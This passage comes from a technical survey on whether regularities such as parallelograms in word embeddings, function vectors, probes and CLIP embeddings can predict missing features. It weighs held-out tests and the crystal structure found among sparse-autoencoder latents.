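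They also tried a method that does without the parallelogram. They trained a classifier to recognise words of the right kind, such as capitals, and multiplied its probability for each word by that word's similarity to *c*. With skip-gram vectors, the three methods had these accuracies:

| Type of relation | One pair | Average of pairs | Classifier and similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical endings | 61.0% | 69.8% | 87.2% |
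| Facts about the world | 26.5% | 34.6% | 43.6% |
| Word formation | 11.2% | 15.2% | 45.6% |
| Dictionary relations | 9.1% | 9.6% | 15.4% |

Averaging helped most with the relations that already worked fairly well. The classifier helped much more with word formation, so the vectors did contain information about these relations, but not as a constant offset. When a parallelogram fails, the rule may therefore be wrong even though the model represents the relation. Rogers and colleagues found that the classifier method did just as well without the ban on input words, so Linzen's main objection does not apply to it.

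However, the classifier is less useful than the parallelogram for predicting an unknown feature, because it scores words that someone has already listed and does not predict where an unlisted one should be.

Some analogies fail because they have several defensible answers, not because of noise. Rogers and colleagues ask what is to lion as river is to trout. *Den*, *savanna* and *zoo* are all defensible, depending on whether the river counts as the trout's home or its habitat. They argue that similarity between relations is a matter of degree, and that analogy is not a rule of inference. The parallelogram model of analogy came from cognitive science. Chen, Peterson and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating vector-space models of analogy*, compared it with human judgements of how similar two relations are. It fitted some relations better than others, and they attribute part of the mismatch to constraints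 that any vector space imposes.

### Why parallelograms arise

Nobody trains word2vec to form parallelograms. It learns only from which words occur near each other, a tendency that researchers often measure by *pointwise mutual information* (PMI):

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) = \log\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

PMI is zero if two words occur together as often as expected by chance, and positive if they occur together more often. Skip-gram learns two vectors for each word, one for the word itself and one for its role as a neighbour. If training fitted the data perfectly, the dot product of one word's vector with another's neighbour vector would equal their PMI minus a constant. A word's vector is then a compressed record of its PMI with every word in the vocabulary.

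Now suppose that for every word *w*

$$\frac{p(w \mid \text{king})}{p(w \mid \text{queen})} = \frac{p(w \mid \text{man})}{p(w \mid \text{woman})}$$

For *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* to form a parallelogram, a word like *his* that is three times as likely near *king* as near *queen* must also be three times as likely near *man* as near *woman*. Taking logarithms turns these ratios into differences of PMI, so the PMI values of *king* and *queen* differ by the same amounts as those of *man* and *woman*. Their vectors must then differ in the same way, which gives a parallelogram. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, proved that for a perfect fit, equal ratios for every neighbouring word are necessary and sufficient, provided that the neighbour vectors span the space.

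They derived a second test, which needs only the counts for the words in the analogy. All pairs in a relation should have the same value of $\mathrm{PMI}(x,y) + \log p(x,y)$. Across the 14 relations in the original test, accuracy tended to be lower when this value varied more between pairs, with a correlation of −0.70. A few extra occurrences change the value a lot for rare pairs, and training also fits those pairs less closely. Countries and their currencies appeared together a median of 19 times in Wikipedia, and the method answered 9.2% of those questions correctly. For common capitals, the median was about 3,400 and the accuracy was 95.4%. Frequency doesn't fully explain accuracy, since cities and states appeared together even more often but the accuracy was only 74.4%.

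Words with several meanings also cause failures, since each word has one vector for all its senses. The analogy "*open* is to *closed* as *high* is to *low*" is reasonable, but Ethayarajh and colleagues expect it to fail because all four words have many other uses.

*Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) explains word analogies using paraphrases. *King* paraphrases the pair *man* and *royal* if it appears near the same words as the two do together. The paper proves that the vector for *king* then equals the sum of the vectors for *man* and *royal*, plus one error that grows as the paraphrase gets worse and another that depends on how statistically dependent *man* and *royal* are. An analogy works when adding and removing the same words turns *man* into *king* and *woman* into *queen*, and these errors stay small.

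Their proof doesn't work in reverse. Two vectors can match even when the paraphrase is false, because the errors may cancel out or compressing the vectors may remove them. They consider exact cancellation very unlikely, but loss through compression is a real possibility. So a latent that lies exactly at a predicted slot might still represent something else, and researchers would have to check which inputs activate it.

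None of these theories is settled. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that the paraphrase account lacks systematic evidence from real text. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (2021) objects that Ethayarajh and colleagues' theory requires the four words to lie in one plane, which seems unlikely because real offsets are so far from parallel.

### Attributes and empty corners

The theory that bears most directly on gaps is that of Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*. They describe each word *i* by a list of *m* yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or not royal, with $\alpha_i^{(k)}$ equal to +1 or −1 for attribute *k*. They assume that each attribute affects the neighbouring words independently of the others. The PMI of two words is then a sum with a separate term for each attribute:

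$$\mathrm{PMI}(i,j) = \sum_{k=1}^{m}\left[\delta_k + \eta_k\left(\alpha_i^{(k)}+\alpha_j^{(k)}\right) + \gamma_k\,\alpha_i^{(k)}\alpha_j^{(k)}\right]$$

The constants $\delta_k$, $\eta_k$ and $\gamma_k$ depend on the attribute but not on the words. Each attribute adds its own term, so changing one attribute moves a word's vector by the same step whatever its other attributes are. The possible words occupy the $2^m$ corners of a box in *m* dimensions, and varying any two attributes while holding the rest fixed gives the four corners of a parallelogram.

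Each corner is a slot for a word with a particular combination of attributes, and no real language fills every slot. To test whether this matters, the researchers simulated 12 attributes, which give 4,096 corners, then kept a random 15% of the words and added noise to the counts. Parallelograms among the remaining words still worked very well. A regularity can therefore hold even when most of its slots are empty, and an empty corner among word vectors may just mean that the language has no such word.

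In another experiment, they took the counts from Wikipedia and erased every co-occurrence between the two words in each pair of a relation, such as *king* with *queen*. Accuracy barely changed. Each word lost only a tiny fraction of its co-occurrences, and those with thousands of other words were enough to keep it in place. This is encouraging for prediction because it means the parallelogram can form even if two related items never appear together.

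Korchinski and colleagues list words with several meanings and attributes arranged in hierarchies as limits of the model. Its independence assumption would also fail if, for example, being female changed the neighbours of a royal word differently from those of an ordinary word.

### Choosing the right subspace in a language model

A modern language model's activation for each word in its context also carries information about spelling, grammar and what might come next. In *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) suspected that this information was obscuring the parallelograms. They studied Llama-2-7b, an open language model from 2023.

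They made use of its *attention heads*, components that copy information from one position in the text to another. Earlier work had identified some heads that copy the meaning of a word and others that copy its literal form. Each head *h* applies two matrices, $V_h$ and $O_h$, whose product determines what it extracts from an activation. Feucht and colleagues added the products for the 80 strongest meaning-copying heads to make a "concept lens":

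$$L = \sum_{h} O_h V_h$$

For each word, they ran a short phrase such as "She travelled to Athens" through the model, took the activation at the last position and multiplied it by *L*. They then checked whether Athens − Greece + China was closest to Beijing. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was 80% with the concept lens and 47% with the raw activations. On capitals, the arithmetic did as well as the model did with five examples in its prompt.

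A "token lens", made from the heads that copy literal form, worked better for changes of spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Plural nouns worked with either lens, but the *-s* on verbs worked only with the token lens, perhaps because the verb ending has more to do with grammatical agreement than with meaning. Cutting *L* from 4,096 dimensions to 256 did not reduce accuracy for either lens.

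The 80% is not comparable with word2vec's overall accuracy of 65.6%, because the search covered only the words in the task instead of a vocabulary of up to a million. But the test was harder in another way, since the input words remained possible answers, and many of the errors were input words. The concept lens therefore partly answers Linzen's objection, since it apparently removes enough irrelevant information for the offset to reach a new word. The result is also easier to trust because the heads came from an earlier study of copying and were not chosen to make analogies work.

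Some relations have no useful fixed offset, even in the right subspace. If "opposite" were a fixed offset *r*, adding it to *possible* would give *impossible*, and adding it again would give *possible*, so 2*r* = 0 and *r* would be zero. Feucht and colleagues use this argument to explain poor results on opposites. It rules out an offset for "opposite of", but not one that only goes from a word to its negated form, such as from *likely* to *unlikely*. Ethayarajh and colleagues correctly answered 55.4% of such questions using word2vec-style vectors.

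*Functional Subspace, where language models can use vector algebra to solve problems* (2026) looked for similar subspaces in six other language models, using tasks such as antonyms and capitals. In a three-dimensional subspace, the words given in the question, the separators and the answers formed distinct clusters. This is weaker evidence than a completed parallelogram, because the clusters can be separate even if the offset between question word and answer varies from pair to pair.

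### Selecting from a list

In all these tests, the fourth word is already in the vocabulary and has a vector, so the search only has to select it from a list. As in any held-out test, even a perfect score would not mean that anything new had been found.

The search also cannot show that a corner is empty. English has *sibling* for a brother or sister but no common word for an aunt or uncle. The point *sibling* − *sister* + *aunt* gives a definite position for the missing word, but the search would return the nearest existing word, perhaps *cousin* or *niece*.

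The *remarry* example suggests that setting a minimum similarity, and counting anything below it as a gap, would not solve this. The one correct answer had a similarity of 0.53 to its predicted point, while the wrong answers ranged from 0.51 to 0.65. A threshold low enough to accept *remarry* would also have accepted most of the wrong words.

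## Hiding a known item and predicting its vector

A word-analogy search can be right even when the predicted point is some distance from the answer. A stricter kind of held-out test does without the list and measures how far the predicted vector is from the real one. If the hidden items have vectors $v_i$ with average $\bar{v}$, and the rule predicts $\hat{v}_i$, a common score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert v_i - \hat{v}_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert v_i - \bar{v} \rVert^2}$$

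A perfect rule scores 1, a rule that does no better than always guessing the average scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The score applies to any regularity, such as a circle with one day of the week removed or a grid with an empty cell. Researchers can also steer the network with a predicted vector and check whether it behaves as the rule implies.

### A task predicted from three other tasks

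Language models can pick up a task from examples in the prompt, even when the prompt never names the task. Given a few words, each followed by its opposite, and then a new word, a capable model will give the new word's opposite. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) found in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* that a small number of attention heads carry a compact code for the task, called a *function vector*.

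To find these heads in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they shuffled the answers in the prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task. They then replaced the output of one head at a time with its average output on correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The ten heads with the largest average effect, out of 448, make up a set $A$. The function vector for a task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ on prompts for that task:

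$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

Adding this vector about a third of the way through the model often makes it perform the task with no examples at all. Over six tasks, average accuracy rose from 5.5% to 57.5% in GPT-J, and from 8.2% to 83.8% in the much larger Llama 2 70B. (These figures cover only questions that the models could answer with ten examples.)

Function vectors differ from the offsets between word vectors. No fixed offset can represent "opposite of", but the function vector for opposites works in GPT-J with 48% accuracy. Function vectors have much less effect in late layers, which suggests that they trigger a computation in later layers rather than simply moving one word to another.

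Some tasks combine a choice of position with a transformation. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", the task First-Copy returns Italy, First-Capital returns Rome and Last-Copy returns France. A fourth task, Last-Capital, should return Paris. If position and transformation contribute separately to the function vector, the parallelogram rule gives the fourth vector from the other three:

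$$\hat{v}_{\text{Last-Capital}} = v_{\text{Last-Copy}} + v_{\text{First-Capital}} - v_{\text{First-Copy}}$$

Todd and colleagues compared this predicted vector with one they extracted in the usual way from Last-Capital prompts, and repeated the comparison for seven other tasks. The table gives each vector's accuracy on prompts without examples, and the unaltered model's accuracy with ten examples.

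| Task on the last item | GPT-J: extracted | GPT-J: predicted | GPT-J: ten examples | Llama 2 70B: extracted | Llama 2 70B: predicted | Llama 2 70B: ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 15% | 60% | 32% | 91% | 94% | 81% |
| Initial letter, capitalised | 76% | 95% | 75% | 60% | 68% | 67% |
| Whole word, capitalised | 64% | 76% | 91% | 93% | 95% | 99% |
| Maker of a product | 30% | 41% | 35% | 34% | 34% | 49% |
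| Past tense | 18% | 29% | 89% | 93% | 94% | 98% |
| Plural | 28% | 29% | 90% | 69% | 69% | 98% |
| Opposite | 2% | 7% | 25% | 43% | 47% | 67% |
| French translation | 16% | 6% | 45% | 13% | 17% | 84% |

In GPT-J, the predicted vector beat the extracted one on seven of the eight tasks, although the difference for plurals is too small to mean much. On three tasks it also beat ten examples. In Llama 2 70B, it matched or beat the extracted vector on every task.

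Both the extracted and predicted vectors did poorly on French translation, even though Llama 2 70B translates well from ten examples. The extracted function vector seems to miss something in this task, so the result is little evidence against the parallelogram rule. The rule failed more clearly on capitals in the mid-sized Llama 2 13B, where the extracted vector had 73% accuracy and the predicted one only 37%. The same arithmetic worked for capitals in both a smaller and a larger model.

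Linzen objected that a word-analogy search may just return a neighbour of a known item. This objection is weaker here because a vector that merely resembled the one for First-Capital would produce Rome, which counts as wrong.

However, Todd and colleagues compared the vectors' accuracies, not the distance between them, and two vectors can produce the same answers while pointing in different directions. The predicted vector also often worked better than the extracted one, which makes the extracted vector a doubtful standard for judging the prediction. The results show that a vector at the predicted position works, but not that the network's own vector for the task lies there.

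Reading the words that a function vector promotes would be a poor substitute for testing the vector in the model. Todd and colleagues built a new vector to match the 100 words that the function vector for opposites promotes most strongly. The new vector's accuracy was 4.8%, compared with 48.2% for the original.

### Maps with a country or a century missing

For places and dates, the regularity is a whole map or timeline. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) ran the names of places, people and works through the Llama 2 models and saved the activations. They trained linear probes to recover latitude and longitude or a year by multiplying an activation by a matrix learned from labelled examples. For Llama 2 70B, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.91 on places outside their training data and 0.84 on the death years of historical figures.

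If the hidden places are chosen at random, the training data will still contain other places from the same countries. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that a network could then score well without having a map. It might have one direction for each country, and the probe could learn each country's latitude from the labels and put every French town in the middle of France. To test this, they withheld a whole country at a time from the probe's training data. They did the same with American states, New York boroughs, centuries, decades and years.

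They scored each prediction by its *proximity error*, the share of all items whose predicted positions are closer to the true location than the item's own prediction. Random guessing gives 0.5. These are the average errors for Llama 2 70B:

| Data | Block | Block in training data | Block withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | Country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the United States | State | 0.121 | 0.188 |
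| Places in New York City | Borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | Century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | Decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | Year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

Withholding a period barely changed the probe's error. Withholding a country more than doubled it, though the error stayed well below chance level, and for New York the probe did only slightly better than chance. On a plot, the probe tended to put the withheld countries in the right direction but in the wrong place. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the network has spatial features of its own, and that the probe memorises how to convert them into degrees. They add that a hierarchy of yes-or-no features for regions that cross national borders could give the same result.

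Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, withheld larger blocks from the same data, leaving out each of five continents in turn when training the probe for Llama 2 7B. When the probe was tested on the continent left out, its $R^2$ fell from 0.89 to −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, which is worse than guessing the average location.

As with Mendeleev's elements, interpolation worked much better than extrapolation. The median error in longitude was 17 degrees for Africa and 24 for Europe, which are in the middle of the range, but 153 for the Americas and 148 for Oceania, which are at its ends. The same happened with death years, which Barenholtz divided into five blocks with equal numbers of people. The median error was between 97 and 133 years for the middle three blocks, close to the 101 years for figures hidden at random, but 337 years for the latest block,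 which covers only about two centuries.

Barenholtz also found that the map is coarser than the high scores suggest. Guessing the average location of each place's true country gives an $R^2$ of at least 0.96, so most of the score comes from getting the country right. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was only 0.35. Fixed vectors for Wikipedia articles, made with a method similar to word2vec, scored 0.79 on the same kind of test. Much of the apparent map may therefore come from words shared by places in the same country, and a slot in the middle of a country would be poorly defined.

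A probe predicts a position on the map from an activation, whereas a gap prediction must predict an activation from an empty position. Kutluozen and Internò (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain why success in one direction does not guarantee success in the other. Any sufficiently rich representation, even a random one, allows accurate linear probes. The probed property may dominate the representation, or it may lie along a few straight directions inside a much larger curved manifold. In the second case, the coordinates of a missing place would determine only a small part of its vector.

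### Combinations as sums of parts

CLIP, an image-text model, has one encoder for images and one for captions, and its training gives a picture and its caption similar vectors, called embeddings. Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, asked whether the embedding of a caption with an attribute *a* and an object *o*, such as "a red car", is close to a sum of parts:

$$u_{a,o} \approx u_0 + u_a + u_o$$

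Here $u_0$ is the average over all captions. The vector $u_a$ is the average over captions with attribute *a*, minus $u_0$, and $u_o$ is calculated the same way for the object. The researchers call these parts "ideal words". The rule extends the parallelogram to a grid, since the step from red car to blue car must equal the step from red house to blue house.

Trager and colleagues proved when the sum would be exact. CLIP's dot products between images and captions act as logarithms of probabilities, so adding vectors corresponds to multiplying probabilities. If the image embeddings span the space, the rule holds exactly if and only if, for every image *y*,

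$$p(a,o \mid y) = p(a \mid y)\,p(o \mid y)$$

The sum should therefore fail when the object changes what the attribute means.

They tested the rule on MIT-States, a set of photographs with labels that combine 115 adjectives and 245 nouns. This makes 28,175 possible pairs, but the sums need only 360 vectors. When they labelled each photograph with the best-matching pair, the captions' own embeddings were right 7.7% of the time and the sums 11.5%. A baseline that added the embeddings of separate captions for the adjective and the noun was right 10.0% of the time. On UT Zappos, a set of shoe photographs, the figures were 12.4%, 10.8% and 8.4%, in the same order. Overall, the sums were roughly as useful as the embeddings they replaced.

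This was not a strict held-out test, because each pair's own embedding contributed to the averages. With $n_a$ attributes and $n_o$ objects, its weight in its own prediction is

$$\frac{1}{n_a} + \frac{1}{n_o} - \frac{1}{n_a n_o}$$

That is 1.3% for MIT-States, too little to matter, but 14% for UT Zappos, which has only 16 attributes and 12 types of shoe.

Another experiment by Trager and colleagues comes closer to predicting something unseen. The task was to find a photograph of a particular garment in a described scene, given five other pictures of the garment. They took the embedding of a description with a general word such as "shirt", subtracted the average image embedding of shirts and added the average for the particular garment. They scored each search as one divided by the rank of the correct photograph. The average score was 37.0%, against 17.6% for the description alone and 28.4%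 for an earlier method that trains a new word for each garment. Adding the garment's average without subtracting the shirt average scored 22.1%.

Some of the additive structure does not come from training. On MIT-States, the average squared error of the sum was 0.23 in the trained encoder, or 29% of the average squared distance between two captions. In an untrained encoder with random weights, the figure was 40%. Any encoder gives related vectors to captions that share a word, so a test on such captions needs an untrained encoder as a baseline. For *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman*, which share no words, the regular shape appeared only after training.

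As the theory suggests, the rule breaks down for phrases such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple", which fitted the sum less well than ordinary combinations. "Green house" can suggest a greenhouse, but when Trager and colleagues fed the phrase's sum to an image generator, it produced houses painted green. Predicting the missing embedding of "green house" this way would therefore give a sensible vector that lacks the greenhouse meaning. The generator also gave poor results for sums that included a difficult setting, such as "underwater" or "in a volcano".

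When a scene contains several objects, a sum of concept vectors also fails to record which concepts belong to which object. *How can embedding models bind concepts?* (2026) reports that CLIP's embeddings of two-object scenes are close to sums of one vector per object, with an $R^2$ of about 0.9 for captions and 0.75 to 0.84 for images. Subtracting one object's vector and adding another's gives a usable embedding of the edited scene. Each object's vector is itself roughly a sum of its concepts. If both sums were exact, "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" would have the same embedding, because they contain the same four concepts. CLIP does often confuse such captions. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) finds that image embeddings and caption embeddings each distinguish the two cases, and attributes the confusion to the comparison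 between images and captions. The information that distinguishes the cases must lie in the part of the embedding that the sum of concepts leaves out.

### Whether new combinations require this geometry

If a network can handle combinations that were absent from its training data, its representations might have to be additive. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved a version of this claim for *k* yes-or-no concepts. They consider linear classifiers that read each concept from an embedding, and make three demands. Every combination must have its own region of the space. Classifiers trained on some of the combinations must be right about all of them. And classifiers trained on different selections must give the same probabilities. The embedding of a combination *c* must then be a sum with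 one part per concept, and the steps for different concepts must be perpendicular:

$$z_c = \sum_{i=1}^{k} u_{i,c_i}, \qquad (u_{i,1}-u_{i,0}) \perp (u_{j,1}-u_{j,0}) \quad \text{for } i \neq j$$

The proof relies on the fact that the standard training method drives a linear classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin between the two classes. For the probabilities not to depend on the selection, every training example must lie exactly on the edge of that margin. Changing one concept then moves the embedding by the same step, whatever the other concepts are.

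This would be an ideal setting for gap predictions. With ten concepts, the embeddings of one combination and the ten others that differ from it in a single concept would determine all 1,024 embeddings.

Real models fall well short of this ideal. Uselis and colleagues measured how well sums fit the embeddings of CLIP, its relative SigLIP and the image model DINO, after keeping only the directions relevant to the concepts and rescaling them. The $R^2$ was between 0.4 and 0.6, against 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. An $R^2$ of 0.4 to 0.6 puts a typical prediction roughly 40 to 50 degrees from the true vector, measured from the average embedding. That is much closer than an unrelated vector, but too far to single out one latent in a crowded dictionary. The steps for different concepts were nearly perpendicular, with average cosines of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder.

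Models with a higher $R^2$ also did better when the researchers trained classifiers on 10% of the combinations and tested them on unseen ones. This correlation fits the theorem, but the requirement stated in the paper's title holds only under the theorem's assumptions, and a model that generalises imperfectly can have an imperfect grid. Uselis and colleagues call the assumption of identical probabilities an idealisation, and they keep the encoder fixed while the classifiers change.

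A plain sum of the parts' vectors may be the wrong way to predict a combination's vector in models that use hyperbolic space, a curved space in which volume grows very quickly with distance from the centre. *Compositionality with Primitives* (2026) studied image-text models of this kind and found that combinations such as "blue car" were consistently further from the centre than either of their parts, since they are more specific.

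### Existence and the choice of test items

A researcher can only hide an item that is already known, so every item in a held-out test comes from a filled slot. The test measures how accurate a prediction is when the item exists, but not how often a slot with no known item has one to find. For example, a rule with 100 slots could perfectly predict the items in 60 of them even if no items existed for the other 40.

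The additive rule gives a vector for "ripe bicycle" just as it does for "ripe tomato". CLIP also embeds both captions, so even a close match between the sum and CLIP's embedding of "ripe bicycle" would not show that CLIP had learned anything about ripe bicycles.

In the map experiments, the network had learned about the withheld countries, and only the probe was trained without them. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) withheld places from the network itself. Park trained small language models on geometric questions about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two of them. The questions identified each city by a number, without giving its coordinates. In a model trained on seven kinds of question, the activations still formed a recognisable map of the world. Park had left out of the training data a group of 100 invented cities in the Atlantic, named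 Atlantis.

Before any further training, Atlantis was a gap in the model. Its coordinates correspond to definite positions on the learned map, so a rule that accurately located hidden real cities would also have predicted vectors for Atlantis's invented cities, even though the model had no such cities.

Park then trained the model on questions that included Atlantis. After training on questions about angles, the model could also use the new cities in other kinds of question, but after training on questions about distances, it could not. When Park trained it on several kinds of question at once, some kinds kept it from adding the new cities to its existing map. A network can therefore learn the missing item without representing it at the predicted position.

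Known items are probably also easier to predict than unknown ones. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the poor results for New York to the obscurity of its places. In Barenholtz's data, the probe for Llama 2 7B had an $R^2$ of about 0.9 on places with a Wikipedia vector and 0.7 on the rest, which are presumably less well documented. If undiscovered features tend to be rare or weak, held-out accuracy will overstate how well a rule predicts them.

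Function vectors allow a more direct test of an empty slot, because researchers can add the predicted vector to the model's activations and see whether the model performs the task. In GPT-J, adding the predicted vector for Last-Capital produced the right answer 60% of the time, nearly twice as often as prompting with ten examples, so vector arithmetic can bring out an ability that prompting mostly fails to elicit. But a model may respond to a vector that it never produces by itself, so researchers would still have to find the vector in activations from ordinary text to show that the feature exists.

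## Crystal structure among sparse autoencoder features

A held-out test needs a rule someone already has in mind. Nobody chooses an SAE's latents by hand, so its dictionary might contain rules nobody has thought of. If many sets of four latents formed parallelograms, any three corners without a fourth would be a gap worth checking. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud et al., 2025) searched for such shapes, which it calls crystals, in Gemma-2-2b, a small open language model.

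### Clustering the differences

Four vectors form a parallelogram if $b-a=d-c$, as in the word analogies. They form a trapezoid if the two steps point the same way but may differ in length:

$$b-a = s\,(d-c), \qquad s>0$$

Li and colleagues give the example of Austria, Vienna, Switzerland and Bern, which form a trapezoid because the step from country to capital has the same direction in both pairs but a different length. A trapezoid is less useful for prediction than a parallelogram because three corners give only the direction in which to look for the fourth.

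Li and colleagues searched for crystals without starting from a list of relations. They took the differences between all pairs of vectors and grouped them with K-means, which starts with *k* centres, then repeatedly assigns each difference to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the average of its group. If the model has a single direction for "capital of", the differences between countries and their capitals should end up in one group, and any two of them would form a crystal. Grouping the differences at their original lengths gives parallelograms, and scaling them all to length 1 first gives trapezoids.

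The first search, among SAE latents, found mostly noise.

One likely source of noise is the use of every difference. Suppose three latents *a*, *b* and *d* are unrelated, so that their vectors are perpendicular. The differences $d-a$ and $d-b$ still have a cosine of

$$\frac{(d-a)\cdot(d-b)}{\lVert d-a\rVert\,\lVert d-b\rVert}=\frac{1}{\sqrt2\,\sqrt2}=\frac12$$

because both end at *d*. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, 16,383 differences end at each latent, and K-means can group them by that shared end point even if they have no relation in common. K-means also returns *k* groups for any data, so the existence of a group means little.

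### Distractor directions

Li and colleagues explain the noise differently. They examined the model's activations in its early layers, where many latents each correspond to a single token (a word or piece of a word). They used word pairs with known relations, taken from Todd and colleagues' work on function vectors. Even these pairs were usually far from forming parallelograms or trapezoids.

In the first layer, the differences varied most along a direction that mainly reflected how much longer one word was than the other. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Bern", whereas "Austria" and "Vienna" are about equally long, so the two steps differ in a way that has nothing to do with capitals. Li and colleagues call such directions *distractor features*, though they couldn't interpret all of them.

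To remove the distractors they used *linear discriminant analysis* (LDA). Let $\delta_i$ be the difference for word pair *i*, $\mu_r$ the average difference for relation *r*, which has $n_r$ pairs, and $\mu$ the average over all pairs. LDA compares the scatter within relations to the scatter between them:

$$S_W=\sum_r\sum_{i\in r}(\delta_i-\mu_r)(\delta_i-\mu_r)^\top, \qquad S_B=\sum_r n_r(\mu_r-\mu)(\mu_r-\mu)^\top$$

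It then keeps the directions *w* for which this ratio is largest:

$$J(w)=\frac{w^\top S_B\,w}{w^\top S_W\,w}$$

LDA discards word length because it varies a lot among pairs of the same relation, which makes the denominator large. After this step, the differences formed much tighter groups, one for each relation, and the countries and capitals example looked much more like a trapezoid. The relations were easier to separate in layer 12, in the middle of the model, than in the early layers.

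Calculating $S_W$ requires knowing which pairs belong to the same relation, so LDA sharpens relations that someone has already labelled but cannot reveal a new one. It might still help to find a missing member of a known relation, such as a capital with no latent, but that is a much narrower goal than predicting unknown features from the geometry.

Tidy groups are also weaker evidence than they appear, because LDA can produce them even from random vectors. When there are fewer labelled pairs than dimensions, some directions have no scatter within any relation, so LDA can shrink each relation to a single point. Fitting LDA on some pairs and plotting others would address this, but Li and colleagues report no such test, no count of crystals and no comparison with random vectors. Their abstract describes crystals as part of the structure of SAE dictionaries, which goes further than their evidence,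 since the clear examples come from activations for known words.

A fairer repeat of the search might multiply the latents' vectors by something like Feucht and colleagues' concept lens, which needs no labels for the relations.

### What chance would produce

Suppose a dictionary for Gemma-2-2b consisted of 16,384 random directions. The model's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and the cosine of two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{2304}\approx 0.021$. The same holds for two differences that share no latent. The dictionary has about 134 million pairs of latents, so the number of ways to compare two differences is

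$$N\approx\tfrac12\,(1.34\times10^8)^2\approx 9\times10^{15}$$

The largest of *N* random values with standard deviation $\sigma$ is roughly

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}\approx 0.021\times 8.6\approx 0.18$$

This formula slightly overestimates, and a more exact version gives 0.17. Chance alone should also produce a few thousand comparisons above 0.15. However, a cosine of 0.17 is an angle of 80 degrees, so random directions would not produce anything close to a parallelogram.

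Almost any real dictionary would beat this baseline, because related latents point in similar directions. Suppose $a$ and $a'$ are near-duplicate latents with a cosine of 0.7, as are $b$ and $b'$, and the two pairs are otherwise unrelated. Then $b-a$ and $b'-a'$ also have a cosine of 0.7, but this parallelogram contains no information beyond the two similarities. A thousand such pairs would produce about a million such parallelograms. Even one pair produces many similar differences. If $x$ and $y$ are any two other latents, $a-x$ and $a'-y$ have a cosine of 0.35, twice the maximum expected by chance, and there are about 270 million ways to choose $x$ and $y$.

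Li and colleagues found strong evidence of such resemblance, since latents that tend to fire in the same documents also lie close together. The amount of resemblance depends on how the SAE is trained. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) used artificial data with known features and found that cosines between latents rise if the SAE uses too many or too few latents at a time, because each latent then mixes several features. *C²R* (2026) measures the overlap by averaging each latent's highest cosine with any other, and presents a training method that lowers this average. A baseline therefore has to come from the dictionary under study.

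The whole cloud of latents is also stretched. In layer 12, Li and colleagues found that the variance along its 100 widest directions falls off as a power law with exponent −0.47. If that held for all 2,304 dimensions, the cloud would behave as if it had only about 1,200 dimensions, and the cosine between two vectors drawn at random from it would have a standard deviation of 0.029.

Two checks would remove most of the trivial cases. The first is to require both pairs of opposite sides to be parallel, since in the near-duplicate cases the short sides, $a'-a$ and $b'-b$, point in unrelated directions. The second is to build a randomized dictionary for comparison by rotating each cluster of similar latents as a unit, independently of the others. This keeps the near-duplicates but destroys any consistent step from one cluster to another.

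There is one more restriction, which comes from the fact that every latent's vector has length 1. Four such vectors lie on a sphere, and a parallelogram with all its corners on a sphere has to be a rectangle. The rule can therefore hold exactly only if the two steps are perpendicular, which requires

$$a\cdot b + a\cdot c - b\cdot c = 1$$

Three unrelated latents don't come close to satisfying this equation, because all their dot products are near zero. Anyone looking for gaps could therefore use it to discard most sets of three latents before predicting a missing feature.

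### Latents made of shared parts

Sets of three that do satisfy the equation arise naturally when latents are combinations of shared parts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each coloured shape, and the sparsity penalty encourages this. If the directions for blue and square are perpendicular and each has strength 1, the penalty for using two separate latents is $2\lambda$. A single latent pointing halfway between them needs a strength of $\sqrt2$, so the penalty is about $1.41\lambda$.

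The nine latents form a grid. Two latents that share a colour or a shape have a cosine of 0.5, two that share neither have a cosine of 0, and the four latents for any two colours and any two shapes form an exact rectangle. If an SAE had learned only eight of the nine, we could use the grid to predict where the ninth should be.

To find the parts, Leask and colleagues trained a *meta-SAE*, an SAE whose inputs are the vectors in another SAE's dictionary. It approximates each latent's vector $d_i$ as a sum of a few *meta-latents* $m_k$:

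$$d_i \approx b + \sum_k g_{ik}\,m_k, \qquad g_{ik}\ge 0$$

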